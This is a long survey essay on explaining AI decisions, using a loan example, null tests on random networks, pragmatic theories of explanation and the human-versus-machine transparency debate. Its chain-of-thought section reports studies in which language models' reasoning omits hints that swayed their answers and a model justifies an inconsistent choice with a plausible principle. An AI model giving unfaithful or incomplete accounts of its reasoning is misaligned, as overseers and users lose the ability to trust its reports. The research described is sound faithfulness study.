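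*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results about neural networks. Before training, a network's parameters are random numbers, so it has learned nothing. Yet several standard methods produce sensible-looking explanations of such networks. Image methods highlight plausible parts of the picture. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features much as Anthropic's transcoders do, find features that seem meaningful. Some methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that perform a task, also succeed on random networks.

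The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and compare. Suppose an explanation of the trained network fits with a score of T, and a researcher repeats the analysis on B copies with random parameters. The p-value, which is small when chance alone would rarely do as well, is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual limit of 0.05.

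The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The first network was BERT, an older language model, and the task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

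Probes do so well on random networks because a word like "wonderful" still produces a distinctive pattern, which the probe can learn to recognise. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network learned to work it out during training. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but this evidence can't separate what it learned from what was already in the words.

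An explanation of a random network can be true. If the lender had chosen its formula at random, LIME could still correctly describe how the formula treats Ana. The explanation would mislead only someone who took it as evidence that the lender had learned something about borrowers. For claims about what a network has learned, though, the comparison with a random network is easy to make and hard to argue against.

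Several incompatible explanations can still pass this test. In the paper's example, a network has two internal parts, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces every output, and so does one that mentions only B. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since they are equally simple. A researcher can distinguish them by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B cannot account for. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal such duplicates, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just one.

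### Reasoning that language models write

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text, before the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that this text can present a valid route to the answer without being a faithful account of how the model got there. It can also leave out factors that affected the answer. The text looks like the ideal explanation because it is in plain language and comes from the model itself, and its orderly appearance may increase trust without justifying it.

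Readers are poor at judging which parts of a model's reasoning text matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took two models' reasoning on simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees 50 questions each about which of four earlier sentences would change the later one if removed. On average, participants got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

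In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step influenced it, while the sentence that first mentioned that distance made no difference. This is a strict test, because removing a remark may change only what the model writes next and not the final answer. People who failed the test might still have known which facts the answer depended on.

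Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at the final answer instead. They had a model continue its reasoning many times from just before a step and from just after it. The importance of the step is

chance of the same final answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two sentences look almost equally important on the page. The first changed nothing, but the second led the model to a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

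Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Special training helped a great deal when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was right. Important steps were fairly rare. Most experiments used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

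Another common test checks whether explanations omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint has evidently influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

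In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied with the kind of hint but had no clear relation to model size.

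| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

These figures are higher than those of 2025, but this doesn't prove that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, up from 39%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient about what counted as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

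A company that hides the reasoning and shows only the final answer removes most of the evidence that a hint influenced the answer. In a rougher check based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the answer shown to the user only about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

These explanations can still be useful despite their omissions. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. They used the prediction score described above, with five other language models as the observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's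 explanation of its own answer contains some information that an outsider wouldn't have.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who saw only the first case could find the principle reasonable and have no reason to doubt it. Because the observers were language models, the scores measure how much information the explanations contain, not how well people would understand them.

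In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to mistakes that models make in ordinary use. The language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min" that didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names had misled it. Karvonen and colleagues still regard many of their investigations' written explanations as probably wrong in part, however compelling, and treat only the measured effects of the edits as fact.

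They also tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. A language model predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and it did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on a model trained to have a hidden habit, so they may be better at revealing a deliberately trained habit than at explaining an everyday mistake.

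Even the measures of faithfulness don't all agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares two ways of testing whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. One edits the reasoning, the other makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and both then check whether the answer changes. The thesis also examines whether training models to do well on one kind of test improves their results on the other. It found the two kinds of faithfulness related but asymmetric, so a good result on one test can't reliably replace running the other.

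## Explanation as an answer to someone's question

Ana and a regulator could both ask the lender why it refused her, and they would need different answers. Pragmatic theories of explanation start from this observation and treat an explanation as an answer to a question that someone asks for a particular purpose. These theories support one argument that a partial explanation can be enough.

### What a why-question contains

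The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, analysed a why-question as having three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact to explain. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he chose it over other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the second question.

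In the loan model, too, the answer depends on the contrast. The lender refused Ana rather than approving her because she has no savings. But she scored 0.4 rather than 0.2 because she has no debt. According to van Fraassen, a why-question presupposes that its topic is the only true member of the contrast class. The lender refused both Ana and Ben, so the question of why it refused Ana rather than Ben has no answer.

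This accounts for some of the disagreement between explanation methods. Ana's SHAP contributions changed when the lender compared her with one approved applicant instead of the average applicant, because the new comparison answers a different question.

Van Fraassen illustrates relevance with a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb" is an impudent answer if the father wonders whether they are expecting company, but a good one if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. Similarly, "no savings" would not help Ana if she wanted to know why the lender cares about savings.

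Van Fraassen compares answers by how likely each is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because more women apply to departments that reject most applicants. Janet's sex may seem to explain her rejection, but once we know that she applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. Van Fraassen gives no formula for combining these criteria and doubts that one would be worthwhile.

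Some philosophers think the contrast class is unnecessary. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben's suggestion that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without it. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (online 2022), a reply to van Fraassen, argues that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" should be read as equivalent. The case for partial explanations doesn't depend on this dispute, as long as everyone knows which alternatives the asker has in mind.

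### What people ask for

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and their biases influence the choice. They find statistics unsatisfying without an underlying cause, so Ana would probably not be satisfied to hear that the lender refuses three quarters of applicants. People also adapt their explanations to what they think the listener already believes.

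*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that people ask contrastive questions when an event surprises them, and that contrastive answers take less effort to give and to follow. *Human-friendly Explanations*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, draws on such findings to recommend giving one to three reasons, even when the truth is more complicated, and mentioning unusual causes. Suppose a student who hasn't studied fails a course because the teacher asked extra questions. The natural explanation is the extra questions if the teacher asks them only 2 times in 100, but the student's failure to study if the teacher nearly always asks them.

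These findings describe what people look for in an explanation, which may differ from what they should look for. The chapter calls it disturbing that people seem to value selectiveness more than truth, and notes that they tend to dismiss explanations that conflict with their beliefs. A lender could follow all the advice about brevity and contrast and still give Ana a false reason. The chapter also makes an exception for developers debugging a model and for anyone legally required to list every influence on a decision, since both need all the causes. Miller's survey concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so it offers less guidance on explaining a whole model.

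### Understanding as success in using a model

Páez complains that pragmatic theories tend to describe how people use the word "explanation" without setting a standard that an explanation should meet. He proposes aiming for understanding instead and judging it by what a person can do. A student who has never heard of the greenhouse effect may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming but not understand why. Someone who understands a model can repair it, profit from it, game it or say what it would do in other circumstances. Other people can test these abilities, and the appropriate test depends on the user.

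A surrogate model can provide this kind of understanding without being entirely accurate. Páez asks only that it be "true enough" for the user's purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He prefers global surrogates, such as small decision trees, to single counterfactuals, which show people how to change an output but not why the change works. In one experiment he cites, people who saw only counterfactuals were no better than people without explanations at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice, so the experiment only partly supports his preference. He also cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user tests.

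By Páez's standard, getting the loan would not prove that Ana understands the model. She could follow the counterfactual by saving some money, keep her job for unrelated reasons, and be approved without knowing that the job mattered. Whether this is a problem depends on whether she wanted to understand the model or only to get a loan.

### The argument from purpose

These views suggest the following argument for partial explanations:

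1. Every explanation selects some factors and leaves out others.
2. Which factors it should select depends on the asker's purpose.
3. Therefore, an explanation that serves the asker's purpose is complete enough.

The first premise is plausible for ordinary events. Van Fraassen's example is the extinction of the Irish elk. Small differences in its speed, hooves or food supply might have saved the species, but the usual explanation mentions only its enormous antlers. In almost every case, nobody could describe all the causes. He also denies that an all-knowing being would have a complete explanation. Such a being would have why-questions only if it had particular interests, and then its questions would depend on context as much as ours do.

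For a small model, though, leaving things out can be a choice. The lender could give Ana its formula and threshold, which show completely how the model turned her answers into a refusal. This explanation would still be incomplete, because it would omit why past loans led to that formula. But a lender that could easily disclose the formula can't justify a one-word reason by pointing out that all explanations are incomplete.

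For the second premise, van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. A physician might blame multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Nobody can simply merge these answers, because the planner keeps the brakes fixed and imagines lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse.

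The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if context alone determines relevance, anything could explain anything. Van Fraassen does let context select only from scientifically relevant factors. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) sets a clearer limit by requiring an explanation to cite a cause. For a machine-learning model, this means that the factor must have affected the output. Ana's purpose can make her savings more relevant than the threshold, but her steady job can't be the reason for the refusal, whatever her purpose. With this limit, the second premise seems right.

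Van Fraassen's theory of questions supplies the definition of "complete enough" that the conclusion needs. An answer is relatively complete if it settles the question when combined with what the question takes for granted. Suppose someone asks a woman whether she wore her black hat or her white one. "Not the white one" leaves open that she wore neither, but it is enough for an asker who is sure that she wore one of them. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports a similar point by the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about transparent models). He argued that someone can completely answer a contrastive question without knowing all the causes, because only the difference between the two cases matters.

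Suppose Ana asks what she needs to get a loan. The full answer is a job and savings. "Savings" is enough if she already knows that she must keep her job, but not if she is planning to resign. So a partial explanation can be complete enough, but that depends on what the asker already knows, and the lender may be wrong about that.

### What an explanation is worth

Harding and colleagues replace van Fraassen's separate criteria with a single measure. They imagine a listener who has to choose an action and whose reward depends on the facts. An explanation is good to the extent that it leads the listener to choose better. In slightly simplified notation, the goodness of an explanation m is

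G(m) = Σ π(a | m)·R(a) − Σ π₀(a)·R(a)

The sums run over the available actions. R(a) is the listener's reward for taking action a, given the actual facts. π(a | m) is the probability that the listener chooses a after hearing the explanation m, and π₀(a) is that probability without an explanation. The first sum is the listener's expected utility with the explanation, and the second is the expected utility without it.

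Suppose Ana can save money or look for a better job, but not both. She thinks each is equally likely to lead to approval, which has a utility of 1 for her. In fact, only saving would work, because the model's output depends on whether she has a steady job but not on how good the job is. Without an explanation, she picks at random and has an expected utility of 0.5.

| What the lender tells Ana | What she does | Expected utility | Worth of the explanation |
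|---|---|---|---|
| "You have no savings" | saves | 1 | +0.5 |
| "Having no debt raised your score" | picks at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Your job was the problem" (false) | looks for a better job | 0 | −0.5 |

The remark about debt is true, and Ana may well accept it, but it doesn't help her choose. The false explanation does harm because she accepts it. If she had dismissed it, she would have picked at random, and the explanation would have been worth 0. The true explanation about savings can't help her unless she believes it. An explanation can affect what she does only if she accepts it, but her acceptance doesn't determine whether the effect is good, so usefulness and acceptance are different standards.

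An explanation's usefulness also differs from how much information it gives. In an example from Harding and colleagues, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the dry weather. A neighbour who doesn't know whether thatch or drought causes fires is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of the four causal stories he considers possible, but only the first helps him decide about the roof.

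Often the explainer doesn't know what the listener is deciding. Harding and colleagues propose replacing the unknown decision with a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores a point if the change would alter the outcome. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, 90% of applicants have jobs and 20% have savings, independently of each other. Changing whether an applicant has savings then changes the decision 90% of the time, while changing whether they have a job changes it only 20% of the time. The lender should therefore explain an approval by mentioning the applicant's savings, the rarer factor.

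If either a job or savings were enough for approval, the figures would be 10% for savings and 80% for a job. The lender should then mention the job, the more common factor. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people choose causes in this way. Their account also fits the example of the student, who fails only by both not studying and facing questions.

### What listeners infer from silence

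A listener can also learn from what an explainer leaves out. Harding and colleagues imagine that Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. Charlie is cross, and Bob asks their friend Alice why. If Alice has time for only one reason and says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday isn't the problem, since she would otherwise have mentioned it.

The same reasoning could mislead Ana. If the lender mentions only savings, she may infer that her job doesn't matter, resign, and lose the loan. If she would have kept her job without an explanation, the true statement "you have no savings" has a value of −0.5 instead of +0.5.

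Whether the lender should add "and keep your job" depends on how likely this mistake is. Harding and colleagues subtract a cost from each message's usefulness, to cover the effort of producing and understanding it. Let q be the chance that Ana draws the wrong conclusion from the short message, and c the extra cost of the longer one, which prevents the mistake. Leaving aside the cost they share, the two messages are worth

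short: (1 − q)·0.5 + q·(−0.5) = 0.5 − q

long: 0.5 − c

The longer message is better whenever q is greater than c. Four extra words take very little effort to read, so the lender should include them even if few applicants would make the mistake. A warning that took three pages to explain might not be worth including.

### Useful falsehoods

If an explanation only has to be useful, a false one might be enough. Suppose the lender tells Ana that it approves everyone with savings. This is wrong for people without jobs, but Ana has a job, so she saves, gets her loan and gains 0.5, just as she would if the lender had told her the truth. If she passes the rule on to Ben, who has no job, he will save and the lender will still refuse him.

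Páez can reply that the rule is true enough for Ana but not for Ben. He compares surrogates with the simplified models that scientists use, which are false in some respects but still help people reason correctly about the matter at hand. Harding and colleagues can give a stricter answer. On their account, "because" claims must cite actual causes, so a false claim about causes isn't a correct explanation, however useful it is, and usefulness serves only to rank explanations that are true.

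The stricter answer is safer when someone else provides the explanation. Ana can't tell whether the rule is wrong in cases that matter to her, and her circumstances may change. The lender could keep the rule simple but accurate by saying that it applies to people with steady jobs. If a surrogate is too complicated to correct this way, its provider should at least say where it fails.

### Agreement as a safeguard

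Explanations of a large neural network are hard to check. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore argue that people should trust an explanation only if it is robust. One requirement is that different methods with the same goal agree about the same case z:

d(E₁(z), φ(E₂(z))) < ε

E₁ and E₂ are the explanations from two methods, φ translates E₂ into the form of E₁, d measures how far apart the two explanations are, and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The methods should also usually give different explanations when the cases are clearly different, since methods that always agree may be insensitive to the model.

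Before making this comparison, Schuster and Boge want each method, on its own, to give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Several kinds of saliency map, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, fail this test. When researchers added a constant shift to the input data, these maps gave incorrect results even though the network's prediction had not changed.

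The requirement fits the pragmatic theory because it applies only to methods that answer the same question, so LIME and the counterfactual can give Ana different kinds of explanation without violating it. But the test of similar cases can be too strict. Ana and Ben differ in one answer and have the same score, yet they need different counterfactuals. A method that gave them similar explanations would be wrong about one of them, unless the tolerance were loose enough to ignore the difference.

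Methods can agree and still be wrong, as Schuster and Boge acknowledge. Their agreement may also not be useful, since every method could agree about Ana's debt without helping her get a loan. Robustness is best treated as evidence that an explanation is true when nobody can check it directly. The asker's purpose still has to determine which true explanation to give.

### Conflicting purposes and unasked questions

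Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the explainer knows all the relevant facts and wants only to help, though they say later work could drop both assumptions. A lender has its own aims, such as avoiding complaints or keeping its formula secret. If it mainly wants Ana to go away satisfied, it will choose whatever explanation she accepts most readily, which might be the false one about her job. She also can't safely draw conclusions from what the lender doesn't mention, because it may have left something out on purpose.

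Ana's purpose can also be a bad guide. If she plans to use a relative's money to game the model, the explanation "no savings" is just as useful to her, but it harms the lender. Harding and colleagues can reply that each party needs a different explanation because each has a different decision to make, as the physician and the civic planner do. This works when the lender can answer each party separately. It doesn't settle whose purpose should prevail when an answer that helps one party harms another, which is a question about fairness and law.

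People may also ask questions that rest on a false assumption, which a cooperative explainer can correct. Suppose Ben asks whether he needs a job or savings, assuming that one would be enough. He actually needs both, and the lender should tell him so. Van Fraassen's theory allows for this kind of reply, which he calls a corrective answer because it denies something the question presupposes.

Someone who doesn't know that there is anything to ask is harder to help. Harding and colleagues assume that the listener knows which factors exist and is unsure only about their values and how they are related. They acknowledge that an explanation is often most useful when it introduces a factor the listener had never considered. The legal experts whom Lakkaraju and Bastani misled saw rules that never mentioned race, so they had little reason to ask whether the model used it. An honest explainer could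 have told them, but when the explainer is dishonest, someone who suspects the problem has to test the model independently.

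## The argument from how people explain their own decisions

Even an honest explainer can give a false reason. Suppose a loan officer, rather than a model, had refused Ana and told her that she needed savings. The officer might sincerely believe this even if Ana's scruffy jacket was the deciding factor. Nobody would ask for a brain scan to find out. Some philosophers conclude that if a sentence or two is good enough from a person, something similar should be enough from a machine.

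### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people hold machines to a double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument in order to criticise it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them.
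3. So it is a mistake to demand it.

This is blunter than what Zerilli and colleagues wrote. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions and disagree with other supporters mainly about what the explanation should contain. They criticized, among others, a committee of the British House of Lords. In 2018 the committee said that AI systems with a substantial effect on someone's life were unacceptable unless they could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks.

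Human officials don't meet that standard. According to Zerilli and colleagues, people may think about a decision for months, but afterwards they usually explain it by picking out one decisive factor from three or four and defending it in a few lines. More detail would often make the explanation less useful. In a later paper, Zerilli imagines a city council that bans tall buildings. The council could publish brain scans of its members taken during the debate, but citizens would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed most of the members.

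### How well people know their own reasons

The claim that people are no more transparent than machines depends on evidence that people often don't know why they made a decision. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a well-known experiment in which 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

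Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), or at most 26% including the cases they mentioned afterwards. When they didn't notice, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

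A listener therefore can't recognise an invented reason by how it sounds. But the experiment doesn't show that people are usually wrong about choices they did make, and picking a face is not much like assessing a loan. Zerilli and colleagues also cite research on people who take more care, which suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, although both try hard to be impartial.

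More recent evidence is more favorable to people's accounts of their own decisions. In five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between options that differed in several respects, as homes for rent do, and then to say how they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices which method each person had used. The participants' accuracy varied widely but was often high. They did better than decision scientists had predicted, and better than informed observers who tried to describe the participants' methods.

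In *Worth the Weight*, language models and 436 people chose between homes with six attributes and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. ChatGPT-4o's stated weights matched its choices significantly less well than people's matched theirs. Three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people.

This supports the first premise for one task, in which the researchers listed every factor that could matter. An officer who reacts to a jacket is reacting to a factor nobody listed, and the hint experiments found that language models, too, often fail to mention what changed their answer. It is also unclear what an accurate self-report is based on. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models then described themselves as risky or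 cautious to match, although nobody had given them that description. They may have detected the tendency in themselves, or the training may have taught them both to take risks and to call themselves risk-takers.

### Keeping to a stated reason

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) accepts that people often misreport the causes of their decisions but denies that this makes them as opaque as machines. People who give a reason usually commit themselves to acting on it in future, and others criticise them if they don't. Suppose the officer refused Ana because of her jacket but blamed her lack of savings. If he approves someone without savings next week, a colleague may ask why. So he starts to check savings, and the reason he gave becomes true of his later decisions.

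Peters finds support in follow-ups to the face experiment. When participants saw a pair again, they tended to pick the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally chosen. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and many defended the opposite view without noticing. The change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the opposite view.

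A method like LIME has no such effect on the model it describes. In Peters's example, a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The model will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices. People who hear the explanation may trust it because they assume a commitment that doesn't exist, and Peters wants someone to tell them that it doesn't. He adds that experts' intuitions, although opaque, often began as rules the experts consciously learned in training.

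Zerilli and colleagues could reply that a commitment about the future doesn't explain why the officer refused Ana last week. To challenge that refusal, she would need to know about the jacket. The lender's model is also consistent without any commitment, since it gives the same score to everyone with the same answers. And the lender itself can make a commitment by promising to refuse people only for stated reasons, testing whether the model complies, and changing it if it doesn't. Peters compares a single person with a single system, leaving aside such combinations of people and programs.

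He also infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons, on the grounds that others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because an applicant usually sees only one of an officer's decisions. The contrast with machines also doesn't fit language models very well. If a model explains one decision and then makes another in the same conversation, its earlier explanation is part of the input and can influence the later decision.

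Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines. That is enough to refute the first premise as a claim about all decisions, but it could still be true that a person's stated reason often explains what caused a particular decision no better than a good post hoc explanation does for a model's decision.

### Why people ask less of human decision-makers

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, mention three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from humans than from algorithms. Their main experiments test whether this happens because people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions.

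In three of these experiments, about 400 online participants each considered either a human or an algorithm doing the same job and rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the decision process. Half of them first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to reveal gaps in what people know.

| Task | Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
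|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing arthritis from scans | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who hadn't yet tried to explain anything believed they understood the humans much better. Among those who had tried, the gap was small for judges and radiologists and less than half as large for recruiters.

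The illusion seems to arise partly because people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that others do the same. In another experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and told others that people find it very difficult. Participants then rated how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses that risk, before and after trying to explain it. For a judge, the average rating fell by 1.38 in the "easy" group and by 0.48 in the "difficult" group. For an algorithm, the two groups did not differ significantly.

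These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how much explanation they demanded, so the link between the two is still an inference. Even if the link is real, someone who realizes they don't understand how judges decide could respond by asking for less explanation from algorithms or more from judges. Bonezzi and colleagues worry that strict transparency rules could keep out algorithms that are more accurate than people. That is a reason to consider the rules' drawbacks, but the illusion doesn't show which standard is right.

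### Whether equal transparency is enough

Hill is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but he objects to the second premise because he thinks hidden processes are more dangerous in a machine. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly and are trained on different data for different goals. Some researchers fear that a powerful AI system pursuing a badly specified goal might turn the universe into paper clips, a risk that even an official who explains decisions badly does not pose. Hill also worries about the more ordinary danger that a model may discriminate in new ways, hidden behind reasons that sound human, while people will go on discriminating in familiar ways.

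A mild example of unfamiliar behaviour is the model that rejected an applicant for German credit but would have accepted the same person for a slightly larger loan. Few loan officers would do that. When an officer tells Ana that she needs savings, she can infer much more from what she knows about people, such as that nobody will refuse her for having saved slightly too much. The theorems about informative explanations support Hill here, although he doesn't use them, because what a recipient can learn depends on what they already know about the decision-maker, and people know much more about one another than about a neural network.

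Zerilli and colleagues have a good answer, which is that the standard should depend on what is at stake and not on who or what decides. For web searches, it may be enough to certify the system before anyone uses it. For parole decisions, they want continuing reviews of how well the decision-maker performs, whether it is a person or a program. If some AI systems are more likely to go badly wrong, the same rule would require stricter checks on them.

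Hill could accept this. He denies defending a double standard, since he would be just as wary of people whose hidden motives were as varied and as indifferent to human welfare as an AI system's might be. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous particular systems are. Nobody can check everything a large language model might do, the way anyone can check all eight cases of the loan formula.

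Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that one algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They answer that a national supreme court does too, and that both should therefore meet a high standard. But their answer leaves out that scale also repeats the same mistakes everywhere. A hundred loan officers make different mistakes, so Ana could try another branch, whereas a flawed model would refuse her at every branch that uses it. Zerilli and colleagues do allow one exception to equal treatment, which is that it would probably be right to hold AI systems to a stricter standard if they could be far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

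In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Mario Günther (not the Günther of the theorems about informative explanations) and Kasirzadeh (2021) make a different objection to the second premise. They argue that anyone who can make an important decision more transparent without undue burden has a reason to do so. This reason applies more often to programs than to brains, because programs are usually easier to inspect and change. On this view, evidence that machines can be more transparent than people strengthens the case for holding machines to a higher standard of transparency.

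This seems right where extra transparency requires little sacrifice. A lender can often replace a neural network with a readable model that is just as accurate, as Rudin recommends. No such replacement exists for a human judge, so the opacity of human reasoning doesn't excuse the lender from trying. Zerilli and colleagues have a stronger case against the House of Lords committee, which was prepared to give up accuracy in fields such as medicine to get systems that people can inspect.

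### Beliefs, aims and predictions

Zerilli's later paper makes a more precise claim, which doesn't require people and machines to be equally opaque. On this view, an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it describes the decision in terms of beliefs and aims, or in some equally brief form, and lets people predict much better than chance what the system will do with other inputs.

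The idea of explaining machines by their beliefs comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's move, one could calculate how electrons flow through its chips (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance). It is far easier to take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, ranking the 20 or 30 available moves, and expecting it to choose one of the best four or so. This stance requires only that treating the computer as if it had beliefs leads to good predictions, whether or not it really has them.

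From the intentional stance, the loan model "believes" that people with both a job and savings will repay, and it "wants" to approve people who will repay. This description predicts all eight decisions. A few beliefs may also be enough to predict the decisions of a more complicated system. Zerilli cites research on a program that uses 137 variables to predict reoffending. Researchers could predict the program's results from a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

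Zerilli's clearest example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that the network relied on snow in the background. "There is snow, so it is a wolf" leaves out nearly everything the network computed, but it is all anyone needs to see that the classification was unjustified. Zerilli therefore counts an explanation as "enough" if it lets someone judge whether a decision was justified. That person must also know the field, because someone who thought snow was part of a wolf would see no problem.

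Four possible reasons for Ana's refusal show that this standard is harder to meet than acceptance. For the third, suppose again that the applicants with both a job and savings are the only ones who own cars.

| Reason given to Ana | Might she accept it? | Does it predict other decisions? | Did the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our criteria" | yes | no | it names no factor |
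| "Your job was the problem" | yes | no, it leads to wrong predictions | no |
| "You do not own a car" | perhaps | yes, for current applicants | no |
| "You have no savings" | yes | yes, for people with jobs | yes |

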